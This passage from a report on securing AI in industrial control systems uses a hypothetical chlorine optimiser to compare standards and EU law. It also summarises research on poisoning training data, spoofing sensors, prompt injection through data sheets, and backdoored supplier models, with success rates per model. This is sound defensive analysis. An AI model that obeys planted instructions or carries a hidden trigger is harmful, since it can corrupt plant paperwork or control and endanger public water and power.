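The ETSI documents cover AI security in general, so they don't close the gap the agencies just described. They would still help the works where 62443 covers little. For example, an assessor could use them to ask where the optimiser's training records came from and who could have altered those records. They provide no way to decide whether 0.8 mg/L is a sensible setpoint on a hot day, which depends on the water and the pipes.

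### NIST's drafts

NIST seemed likely to add AI to its main guide to OT security, SP 800-82, this year. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), dated 22 January, proposed new or expanded guidance in Revision 4 on technologies including AI and machine learning, digital twins, zero trust and cloud services. NIST asked readers which of the technologies it should highlight.

The public draft followed in September. NIST's bulletin announcing this fourth revision of the guide by Stouffer and colleagues lists six updates. They include cloud services, zero trust, and water and wastewater systems, but not AI or machine learning. This suggests that AI isn't a main subject of the revision, though the draft may discuss it in a passage too short for the bulletin to mention. The comment period is over, but NIST may still change the text.

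A separate NIST project addresses the subject directly. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced on 7 April that NIST would write a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A NIST profile adapts a general framework to a particular setting. This one adapts the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for finding and managing the risks of any AI system.

Two of the note's examples fit the water works closely. One is a plant monitoring system that checks for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity", meaning conditions in which nobody has confirmed that the model works. A heatwave would be such a condition for the chlorine optimiser. The other is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully under adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors. With both features, the optimiser might have detected that the hot afternoon was outside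 its verified conditions, held the last good setpoint and alerted an operator.

Sheh and Stanley also promise to address the sector's need for deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation. Deterministic behaviour will be difficult for language models because they have built-in randomness, and the two-page announcement doesn't explain how the profile will reconcile the two. Sheh and Stanley ask operators to send in their use cases, their sources of confusion and the policies that need reinterpreting for AI. The profile is still a plan, so a plant can't yet assess its optimiser against it.

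NIST's other profile, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is about cyber security in organisations of every kind. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each area, it considers the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, such as detecting an attack or recovering from one.

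For the works, the first area would cover the optimiser's server, model file and training data. The second would cover a machine-learning tool that looks for intruders on the plant network, and the third would cover an attacker who uses AI to find a way in. The profile is for managing cyber security risk, so it would help more with an optimiser that someone has tampered with than with one that is simply wrong. Megas and colleagues don't intend it to replace existing frameworks. They mention that NIST is developing a companion series to adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI systems, much as the overlay in SP 800-82 adapts it to OT.

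A more recent draft, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November 2026, focuses on agents. It is a new edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with an index of attacks on agentic systems and methods for reducing the damage. Comments are open until 18 December. The taxonomy gives engineers common names for attacks, which other standards can use. This is modest but useful, since people who mean different things by "poisoning" will write incompatible requirements.

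Finding these newer documents requires searching for "SI" as well as "AI". The November draft refers to "SI systems" throughout because of the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence” And Signals Potential Federal Legislative*, a law firm's summary, agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" for AI in official communications and policy documents. Earlier documents, including the joint principles, keep their wording. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now the new term covers even a small chlorine model. The order also starts work on a new legal definition that might give more weight to frontier systems. If Congress adopted one, plants would have to check whether a rule about SI still covered their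 older and simpler models.

### Who has to follow US guidance

NIST's documents are voluntary for private companies, but contracts can make them compulsory. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, another law-firm article, gives the example of SP 800-53, which contractors must implement under federal procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services. A cloud company that hosts the optimiser may therefore already meet those controls to keep its federal customers, even if the works never asked for them.

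CISA can issue binding directives only to federal civilian agencies, not to private and local operators such as the invented works. Even for federal buildings, no directive sets minimum practices for OT, according to an industry coalition quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. The coalition asked CISA in October 2026 to issue one, arguing that it would also show private operators what the government regards as good practice.

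A binding rule would not guarantee compliance. Federal agencies had to list their networked OT and connected devices by September 2024. The same article reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that only seven of the 22 agencies it reviewed had fully met the requirements. The joint principles call for private operators to list their AI components but set no deadline, so most probably have not done so.

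On 8 October 2026, the NSA published advice on applying zero trust to OT, mainly for national security systems, the Department of War's networks and defence contractors. The NSA warns that adding AI to OT creates new risks and new ways in for attackers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* notes that the announcement set no deadline for acting on the advice.

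### When the EU AI Act treats a component as high-risk

The European Union has gone further and written duties for some of these systems into law. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets its heaviest ordinary duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

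Whether the chlorine optimiser belongs there depends on the meaning of "safety component". Under Article 3 of the Act, a component qualifies if it performs a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The optimiser seems to meet the second condition, because a bad setpoint can leave a town with unsafe water. The vendor could reply that it sells the optimiser to save chlorine and that the PLC's permitted range protects the public, but that defence is weak if a value inside the range can do harm, as 0.8 mg/L did in the heatwave.

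Recital 55, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure. The optimiser fits the second part of this description, since the works can dose chlorine without it. A learned controller that replaced the PID rule would not, because the pump couldn't run properly without the model. Read literally, the recital would therefore exclude the controller, even though it has more power over the process than the optimiser. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the definition in Article 3 should prevail. A vendor that wanted to avoid the high-risk class could still argue that the recital excludes its controller.

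The same recital excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so a machine-learning tool that only watches the plant network for intruders is not high-risk under this entry. The exclusion is defensible because operators need to deploy and update such tools quickly, and a detector that only raises an alarm doesn't affect the process. It is harder to defend for a tool that can block traffic. If the tool mistook an operator's stop command for an attack and blocked it, the physical result could be as bad as that of a wrong setpoint. The word "solely" also leaves room for dispute about products that use one model to detect both intruders and equipment faults.

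A system in a listed area can be exempt from the class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes that judgement itself, documents it and registers the system. An optimiser that only displays a forecast might qualify, but the exemption would be harder to justify for one that writes setpoints.

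### What the AI Act requires, and when

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The optimiser's vendor would be the provider, and the works would be the deployer. If the works built the optimiser itself and put it into service under its own name, it would have the duties of both.

A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its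 logs for at least six months.

The Act's accuracy requirement covers a kind of failure that 62443 leaves out. For example, a vendor that had never tested its model on hot days would have trouble showing that the model was suitable for a water works in summer. The Act doesn't give a figure for acceptable accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards. It also has separate rules for systems that change after they enter service.

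The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They must report such a disruption within two days of becoming aware of it. The duty likewise applies whether an optimiser caused the disruption because it was hacked or because it made a bad decision.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the supporting standards were late. The table shows the original dates beside the proposed ones. It also includes the Cyber Resilience Act, which the Commission did not propose to postpone.

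| Duties | Who has them | Date in the law as adopted | Latest date in the November 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: AI safety components of products that other EU laws regulate, such as lifts | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Manufacturers | 11 September 2026 | No change |
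| Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties | Manufacturers | 11 December 2027 | No change |

Operators should check the current consolidated text of the AI Act for the date that applies, because many compliance guides still print the 2024 timetable. A plant that orders an optimiser expecting the vendor to have completed the Act's documentation may find that the vendor considers it due in a later year. The plant can still ask for the documents in the contract.

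### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, with or without AI. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, which must design the product securely, assess its cyber security risks and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. OT equipment usually lasts much longer than five years, although the Act calls for the manufacturer to consider how long customers will use the product.

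Whether the Act covers the optimiser depends largely on how the vendor sells it. Software that the works installs on its own server is a product under the Act. Any part of the product that runs in the vendor's cloud is also covered if the vendor is responsible for that software and the product would lose one of its functions without it. An optimiser offered purely as an online service, with no product at the plant, would generally fall outside the Act and come under the NIS2 directive's rules for service providers and operators. Two works using the same model could therefore have different legal protection, depending on whether it is supplied as installed software or as an online service.

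Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A model that chooses badly in hot weather isn't a vulnerability in this sense, so the vendor would have nothing to report. Like the security standards behind it, the Act doesn't cover such failures, which are left to the AI Act. A high-risk AI product that satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cyber security requirement. This saves the vendor some duplicate work, but the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and human oversight still have to be met separately.

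### Electricity and nuclear regulators

Regulators of particular industries can be more specific than a general AI law because they know what a dangerous failure looks like in the plants they oversee. The binding NERC CIP rules for the North American grid, for example, protect a computer or device if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. This test depends on the effect on the grid, not on how the software works, so a learned component that issues commands to a power station can fall under the rules like any other program.

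The 15-minute limit suits fast equipment such as protective relays better than a model whose mistakes build up slowly. A forecasting model that underestimates tomorrow's demand might leave the grid short of power many hours later, and its owner could argue that the server running it is outside the rules. Operators have good reason to want a limit, since otherwise almost every office computer at a utility would fall under the rules. But the limit would probably miss a grid model that, like the chlorine optimiser, does its damage over an afternoon.

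Nuclear regulators have so far written mainly about how they will judge AI and have not created separate rules for it. The UK, US and Canadian regulators published a joint paper of considerations for AI in nuclear applications in September 2024. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already outlined a scale of autonomy in its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. AI assists human decisions at level 1, augments them at level 2, makes decisions under human supervision at level 3, and makes them without human intervention at level 4. The commission offers the scale as a way to plan its reviews, and greater autonomy is likely to require closer scrutiny.

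The chlorine optimiser would sit at level 1 or 2 while operators enter its suggestions, and at level 3 once its server sends setpoints under their supervision. The AI Act's high-risk label may not reflect this change, because the Act could put the optimiser in the same class before and after the works connects it to the pump. But the scale doesn't measure how much damage a decision can do. A level 3 model that controls the lights in a visitor centre needs far less scrutiny than a level 2 model that advises on reactor cooling, so a regulator has to consider the consequences of failure as well as the degree of autonomy.

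## Integrity when behaviour comes from data

A model can output a chlorine dose that is too low because it was poorly trained or because someone deliberately caused the error. Deliberate manipulation is a security problem and falls under the system integrity requirement, which prohibits unauthorised changes to code, configuration and messages.

That requirement suits a PLC program, whose code and settings determine what it does. If both match what the engineer approved, the program will run the pump as intended. The code of a learned component may do little more than multiply and add long lists of numbers. The component's behaviour depends on the values of those numbers, called weights, which a training program computed from data. Anyone who can influence the training data, or the inputs to the finished model, may be able to make the model harm the plant while its code and configuration still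 pass inspection.

The water works can use a digital signature to check the integrity of a model file. The vendor computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the works' server recomputes the fingerprint before loading the file. Changing a single weight would change the fingerprint. The works can also set access rules for who may alter or send what, and confine traffic to approved conduits.

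*Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, sorts attacks on industrial AI by their timing. Poisoning corrupts the training data, and evasion alters the inputs of a model already in service. In extraction, an attacker queries a model repeatedly to work out its internals. This mainly threatens confidentiality, but a stolen copy also helps the attacker prepare the other attacks. Plants that use language models or buy their models from outside also have to consider hidden instructions and compromised suppliers.

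| Attack | Would a signature catch it? | Would an access rule? | Would a conduit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | No, the vendor signs the model after training it | Only a rule that protects the stored records | No, the records travel by an approved path |
| Misleading sensor inputs | Only if the sensor signs its readings and the attacker alters them on the way | No, the sensor has permission to report | No, the model needs the readings |
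| Instructions hidden in text | No, the model file is unchanged | It limits what the tool can do afterwards | No, if the plant lets the document in |
| Compromised model supplier | No, the supplier holds the key | No, the model has its normal permissions | No, the update path is approved |

For a fuller list, CISA and ASD's ACSC refer security teams to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI-enabled systems. They recommend using it alongside ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary intrusions.

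### Corrupted training data

Suppose an intruder edits past readings in the works' historian so that low setpoints appear to have kept the water safe on hot days. The vendor retrains the optimiser on these records, tests it on a held-back portion of them, finds it accurate and signs it. On the next hot afternoon, the optimiser outputs a setpoint of 0.8 mg/L. An access rule on the historian could have prevented this, but a works may guard that database less closely than the PLC because old readings didn't affect the pumps until they were used to train a model.

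Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how small amounts of corrupted training data affect anomaly detectors, which learn what normal operation looks like and flag departures from it. They trained 11 detectors on records from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed for security research. They then added recorded attacks, passed off as normal operation, to the clean training data, increasing it by between 1% and 10%. Their main score, F1, combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of attacks detected, and a perfect detector scores 1.

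The best detector on clean data was a neural network that reads sequences of measurements. With 1% contamination, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Two older, simpler methods, principal component analysis and a support vector machine, scored about 0.81 on clean data, and their scores never fell by more than 0.07. Adding random noise to normal records had little effect on any of the detectors.

The attacker in this study could change the training data but not the live plant or the separate data used to set the alarm thresholds. Keeping the threshold data clean favours the defender, since bad records in a real archive would probably reach that data too. The attacker also had recorded attacks to use, though a plant could corrupt its own detector in a similar way by labelling an old incident as normal operation. A corrupted detector only fails to raise alarms, so an attacker would still need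 another way to harm the process.

Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, study controllers that an engineer designs directly from a recorded experiment, without first building a mathematical model of the plant. The attacker rewrites the recorded measurements so that they describe a plant whose dynamics differ from the real one's by a fixed shift. A controller that stabilises this fictitious plant is then wrong for the real one by the same amount. The paper proves that, if the shift is large enough, every such controller makes the real plant unstable. The attacker needs the stored data but no access to live sensors, no model of the plant and no knowledge of the engineer's design method.

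The theorem covers linear systems in which sensors measure every relevant variable, and few real processes meet those conditions. Commissioning tests would probably also expose an unstable loop before anyone relied on it. A more patient attacker might instead create a controller that performs badly only on hot days. The theorem doesn't address that case, and a commissioning test in cool weather wouldn't detect it.

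Poisoning seems to pose a risk beyond that of an ordinary intrusion. Stored records may be easier to reach than the control zone, particularly if the vendor keeps a copy, and expelling the intruder doesn't undo what the model has learned. However, the attacker has to wait for the next training run and can't be sure of the result.

### Misleading sensor inputs

False readings can also make ordinary controllers act wrongly. If the outlet sensor reports 1.5 mg/L when the true level is 1.1, the PID rule slows the pump even with no model involved. A learned component therefore adds risk mainly when it uses instruments that no automatic loop used before. At the invented works, only the operators used to see the temperature reading, but the learned component now uses it too, so a false reading can lower the setpoint.

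Some learned controllers depend on many instruments. The controller in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) doses chlorine at five points in a simulated network, using chlorine readings from 17 places and flow readings from two pipes. In a real network, many of those instruments would be in places harder to guard than the treatment works. A model with 19 readings could learn to discount one that disagrees with the rest, but ordinary training does not guarantee that it will.

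Two studies from 2020 suggest how many sensors an attacker must control to stay hidden. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks from a neural network monitoring SWaT by compromising an average of 2.87 of its 12 sensors. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the monitored values, although subtler changes to fewer sensors could succeed. Both studies assumed the attacker could already rewrite readings from field devices, so their results matter less if the plant can keep intruders away from those devices.

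False readings can look normal. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, designed disturbances that stay within each instrument's permitted range and so don't trigger a simple limit alarm. Blakely added them to records from a simulated chemical process and from a real liquid-sodium facility. Detection rates on the simulator did not carry over to the real facility, which is a reason for caution about any result from simulation alone.

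### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its user's instructions and the document it is working on as a single sequence of text, and it has no reliable way to separate commands from content. In a prompt injection, someone puts an instruction in the document and the model follows it as if the user had written it. The attacker needs no access to the plant. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place content where the model will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a database record.

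At the water works, an engineer might ask an assistant to draft a PLC routine for a new chlorine sensor from the manufacturer's data sheet. If text planted in the data sheet makes the assistant use the wrong conversion factor, the PLC will misread the sensor. Access controls would not block the data sheet, because the assistant has permission to read it and it arrived by the usual route.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested planted instructions on five language models handling six kinds of industrial paperwork, including safety data sheets, maintenance orders and quality reports. The instructions succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The rate was 57.0% for instructions inside the source document, where an outsider could put them, and 73.2% for instructions added to the prompt itself, which in practice would require access to the plant's own software.

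The rates for individual models ranged from 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the five were small open models, each with a rate above 80%, so the average is a poor guide to the strongest models now available. It may be more relevant to industrial plants, since a plant that wants its assistant to run on site without an internet connection may well choose a small open model.

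Even the Claude model accepted false information in 45% of the trials designed to plant it, though it almost always ignored cruder commands to abandon its task. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction resembles a normal request, since people do tell models that a figure is out of date. In one trial the model spotted a planted section containing a confidential reference, then repeated the reference in its warning. The documents were synthetic and no machinery was involved, so the study measures only errors in paperwork. Whether such errors would affect equipment such as a pump depends on who checks the paperwork.

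Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, tested how corrupted inputs affect maintenance decisions. Their agent read simulated engine data, consulted manuals and decided how urgently an engine needed work. Planted text produced the attacker's chosen decision in 29% of cases, and altered sensor data produced a harmful decision in 54% of the cases where one was possible. Arunkumar and colleagues then added a check on which tools the agent could use and whether the values it passed to them came from retrieved text, but neither figure changed. A false estimate of an engine's remaining life came from a permitted source and went to a permitted tool, so it passed the check.

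The same check did stop planted part numbers, because it could trace them to the manuals. The agent often broke its maintenance rule even when nobody was attacking it, so the percentages may reflect the weakness of one mid-sized model. The check's failure is easier to generalise, because it would apply to any agent permitted to make the harmful decision.

### A compromised supplier

A supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems, can train a model to have a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An acceptance test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the model works normally on other inputs. Ordinary software from a supplier can also contain malicious code, but an engineer who has the code can in principle find it by reading, whereas nobody can reliably find a backdoor by examining a model's weights.

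*BadTime* (2025) considers a customer that sends its data to an outside training service controlled by the attacker. The customer can inspect the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), and it will match the order. In *When the World Lies* (2026), the attacker is further up the supply chain and tampers only with a pretrained model that predicts how a system will respond. The victim then uses that model as a base to train its own controller on clean data. An honest, careful optimiser vendor could therefore still sell a product with a backdoor.

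*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the physical effect of a backdoored forecasting model on simulated local power grids. The model predicted the output of sources such as solar panels, and an optimiser used the predictions to schedule equipment. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored model was nearly as accurate as a clean one. In the voltage-control task, voltage violations averaged 0.12% with the clean model and 0.80% when the attacker triggered the backdoor. In one example from a more complex task, an inflated solar forecast left batteries short of charge for the evening, so the operator had to cut back electric-car charging and buy power at peak prices.

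This attacker needs a great deal of access, with control of the training data to plant the backdoor and of live inputs to trigger it. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) also assumes compromised devices on the grid and influence over training. Someone who can falsify live inputs can do harm without a backdoor. Chen and colleagues' comparison includes an attack on inputs alone, which produced a violation rate of 0.39% in the same task. That attack targeted an older type of forecasting model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the backdoor about doubled the damage.

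A backdoor therefore adds modestly to the risk at a plant whose inputs are already exposed. The larger concern is that one vendor may serve hundreds of plants, so a single compromise could set up the same failure in all of them. The access these attacks require is also getting easier to gain, because AI reduces the skill and time needed to break into industrial networks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that AI models achieved all eight attack objectives in a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, and once moved from the network perimeter into the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

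### What the remedies leave uncovered

Data provenance means keeping a record of where each piece of training data came from and who could have changed it. The works could fingerprint each day's readings as the historian stores them and compare the fingerprints before every training run, which would expose the edited summer records. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to control who can view, access or modify OT data. But provenance can't correct a reading that was false when the sensor took it, or verify the years of records that predate the scheme.

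Operators who can't verify a plant's records could choose a model that tolerates bad data. In Ozbek and colleagues' test, principal component analysis scored about 0.07 lower on F1 than the best neural network on clean data, but contamination barely affected its performance. It also trained in 1.5 seconds, against about 140 for the network. The test covered only detectors on one testbed, so it doesn't show that a simple optimiser would be equally robust.

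A software bill of materials lists the components inside a product. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to request one from vendors and to ask where the AI models in a product come from. An AI bill of materials extends the list to pretrained models and training datasets. If researchers found a backdoor in a widely used pretrained model, the works could check whether its optimiser was built on that model instead of waiting for the vendor to find out. However, the list would not show that a dataset had been poisoned, and a dishonest supplier could leave items out.

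Operators can also demand better security from the supplier. The secure development process in part 4-1 of ISA/IEC 62443 makes it harder for an outsider to reach the vendor's training servers, and the joint principles suggest asking for proof of regular audits. These measures help against a break-in at the vendor, but much less against a tampered model that the vendor unknowingly downloaded. Training the model in-house would avoid relying on an outside training service, but few waterworks have the staff for it, and those that do would probably also start from someone else's pretrained model.

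Independent sensors are the only one of these remedies that checks the water itself. The joint principles recommend training staff to compare AI output with other sensors and their own senses. The works could install a second chlorine analyser at the far end of the pipe network, with its own wiring and no connection to the optimiser. It would detect low chlorine there whether the cause was poisoned data, a false temperature reading or a backdoor. The separate wiring matters because an attacker who can reach both analysers through one data network can make their readings match.

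The second analyser would still detect the problem only after the underdosed water had travelled through the pipes. Some model outputs also cannot be checked against an instrument. No sensor directly measures how many days a bearing has left, so operators who doubt a model's forecast may have to stop the machine and inspect the bearing.

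## Change control for models that drift, are retrained or keep learning

Even if nobody tampers with a model, it can become unsafe after a plant approves it, because the process or the model itself changes. Plants already have a procedure for managing changes to equipment and software. How well it works for a learned component depends on which of four situations the plant is in.

The easiest case to manage is a fixed model in a stable process. The works installs the chlorine optimiser, nobody alters its weights, and the water, pipes and demand stay much as they were in the training records. Drift occurs when the model stays fixed but the process moves away from those records. The heatwave error wasn't quite drift, because the hot weather passed, but similar errors would count as drift if such summers became normal.

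Under scheduled retraining, the vendor computes new weights from recent records at set intervals, say monthly, and the works installs the new file. The model is fixed between updates, so it can still drift for a few weeks at a time. A continuously learning optimiser adjusts its own weights while it runs, for example after each of its 96 daily setpoints.

### How a plant controls changes

Suppose the works wants to install new firmware on its PLC. It starts from an approved baseline, a record of what it has installed and the settings it uses. An engineer requests the change and tests the firmware on a spare PLC. Someone with the authority to approve the change does so, and the engineer installs the firmware and updates the record. The works keeps the old firmware so that it can reinstall it if the pump malfunctions. This procedure works because a PLC runs the same program between approved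 changes.

Part 2-1 of ISA/IEC 62443, on the asset owner's security programme, has requirements for each step. Under configuration management, IEC lists an inventory baseline, infrastructure drawings, configuration settings and change control. Another group requires the owner to authenticate, validate and track security patches. To make it possible to reverse a change, the owner must also make backups, verify them and be able to restore from them. Part 2-3, an older technical report, recommends a common format for owners and suppliers to exchange patch information, according to IEC.

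These requirements suit equipment that changes rarely. IEC (2024) notes that a control system can last more than 20 years. An optimiser retrained every month would go through at least 240 versions in that time.

### Whether the baseline includes the model

None of the requirement titles in part 2-1 mentions a model, its weights or its training data. An assessor could treat the weights as a software component or as configuration settings, and either reading would bring a new model file under change control. But a plant could also keep an inventory that lists only "chlorine optimiser, version 3", which wouldn't show that the weights had changed. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that cross-references security standards, matches the inventory baseline to its own control for asset inventories, which suggests that the baseline covers what the plant owns rather than how each item behaves.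 Training data fits more naturally under part 2-1's requirements for data integrity. Those would help protect the historian's records, but they wouldn't require the plant to treat a new batch of records as a change to the optimiser.

NERC, which writes the North American grid's reliability standards, is more specific in CIP-010, its standard for configuration changes. In CIP-010-4, the version now in force, the baseline has five items: the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source applications, custom software, open network ports and security patches. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020) explains that a change to any of them triggers the change process. The operator must authorise the change, check that it hasn't weakened the relevant security controls, and update the baseline within 30 days. For the systems with the highest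 impact on the grid, the operator must also normally test the change first, and must check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

The list includes neither weights nor training data. Suppose a grid operator used a learned optimiser to choose voltage settings. If the vendor delivered each retrained model as a new version of the application, the version number would change and trigger a review. If the application fetched a new weights file but kept its version number, the operator could argue that the baseline hadn't changed. The best counter-argument is that the weights are custom software, a category that NERC says may include locally written scripts. However, a weights file holds numbers, not instructions, and the standard doesn't specify whether such a file counts as custom software. Training data fits the list even less well, since it often sits on another machine.

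The next version, CIP-010-5, drops the list. The US federal energy regulator approved it and ten related standards on 19 March 2026 in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the standards become mandatory in 2028, but operators may adopt them as early as six months after the order took effect in May 2026. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that software now often runs on temporary virtual machines, which may patch themselves each time they start, so a list of what is installed on a server soon goes out of date. Operators must instead authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls", which includes a new password policy but not a user's new password.

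This rule concerns the behaviour of firewalls, login rules and malware scanners. New weights that made the voltage optimiser choose worse settings would change none of these. However, NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024) gives software updates as an example of a change that may affect a security control, so whether the rule covers new weights could again depend on how the vendor packages the model.

A learned intrusion detector is a harder case because it is itself a security control. NERC excludes regular malware signature updates from change control because, it says, they don't alter how the scanner works. New weights are only weakly comparable to a signature update, though a vendor could present them as one. Retraining can change the detector's response to everything on the network, while a new signature adds an entry to a list.

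The new standards also include an exception that lets an operator use an equally effective measure of its own choosing when a system can't perform a required action. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, which could also describe a sealed appliance that updates its model without reporting the change. FERC was concerned that operators would apply the exception without oversight, and ordered NERC to set criteria for it and to make operators report its use.

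Another grid standard, CIP-015-1, introduces behavioural baselines, which describe normal network activity. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* contrasts them with the configuration baselines of CIP-010. An optimiser that sent worse setpoints at the usual times would still match its behavioural baseline.

### The four cases at the water works

If the works adopts the stricter reading and adds the model file's fingerprint to its baseline, the four cases look like this.

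| Case | What changes after approval | Events to review | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, stable process | Nothing important | None | Reload the approved file |
| Fixed model, changing process | The water, pipes, demand or sensors | None for the model | Switch to a fixed setpoint; the approved file is already running |
| Monthly retraining | The weights | 12 a year | Reload last month's file, if it still suits the water |
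| Continuous learning | The weights | 96 a day | Reload a saved copy, if the works keeps them |

Drift is the most awkward case because the risk rises while the baseline stays correct. Chlorine decays roughly exponentially as water travels through the pipes. If the level at the outlet is C₀ and the decay rate is k, the level after t hours is

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−kt)

Suppose the farthest homes are 12 hours away, and the works aims for at least 0.5 mg/L there. When the works approved the optimiser, k was 0.05 per hour, so a setpoint of 1.2 mg/L gave those homes 0.66 mg/L. Over several years, deposits build up in the pipes and k rises to 0.10 per hour. The same setpoint now gives them 0.36 mg/L. Reaching 0.5 mg/L would take a setpoint of about 1.66 mg/L, which is within the permitted range, but the optimiser still outputs 1.2 mg/L because its weights and its readings at the works have not changed.

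When a model drifts, nobody has requested a change, so there is nothing to review, and the model's fingerprint still matches. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to define a known good state so that they can tell when to restore a system from backup. That usual remedy doesn't correct drift, because the backup is identical to the running model.

Some drift does start with a recorded event. If the works switches to a new reservoir, someone will file a change request for the valves and pipes, but it probably won't mention the optimiser, because nobody is altering it. The works could easily fix this by adding a question to the form about which models were trained on data from the old arrangement. It could also record the conditions in which it tested the model and treat operation outside them as a change, an idea based on Sheh and Stanley's verified regions of validity. This would work for water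 temperature, which the works already measures, but covering the decay rate would also require measuring chlorine far down the network. Slow changes like the deposits need scheduled reviews or statistical monitoring.

Scheduled retraining fits the procedure better, since an engineer can test and approve each new file. Testing is the hard part, because a new model may be more accurate on average but worse on hot days. The engineer would learn very little from comparing the two models' weights number by number, and more from comparing their outputs. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, describes two ways to measure how far a modified general-purpose model has moved from the original. One compares their capabilities or individual answers directly, and the other uses indirect measures based on how the developer made the modification. The works could make the direct comparison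 by running a year of past readings, 35,040 sets, through both versions of the optimiser. An engineer could then examine the cases where the setpoints differ by more than 0.1 mg/L, but would still have to judge which version was right.

With continuous learning, every update is a change. If each review took half an hour, the works' 96 updates a day would need 48 hours of review. A threshold could exempt trivial updates, much as NERC didn't want CIP-010 to cover events such as a system writing to its log hundreds of times an hour. Any threshold has to apply to the total distance from the last approved version, because updates that look unimportant individually can add up. If each one lowered the setpoint for a given set of readings by 0.001 mg/L, that setpoint would be 0.48 mg/L lower after five days.

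The optimiser would also learn from data shaped by its own decisions. If it never tried 1.6 mg/L on a warm day, it would have no data on whether 1.6 worked better than 1.2. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of such feedback loops, at least where biased outputs could influence later inputs.

### Three remedies and what they cost

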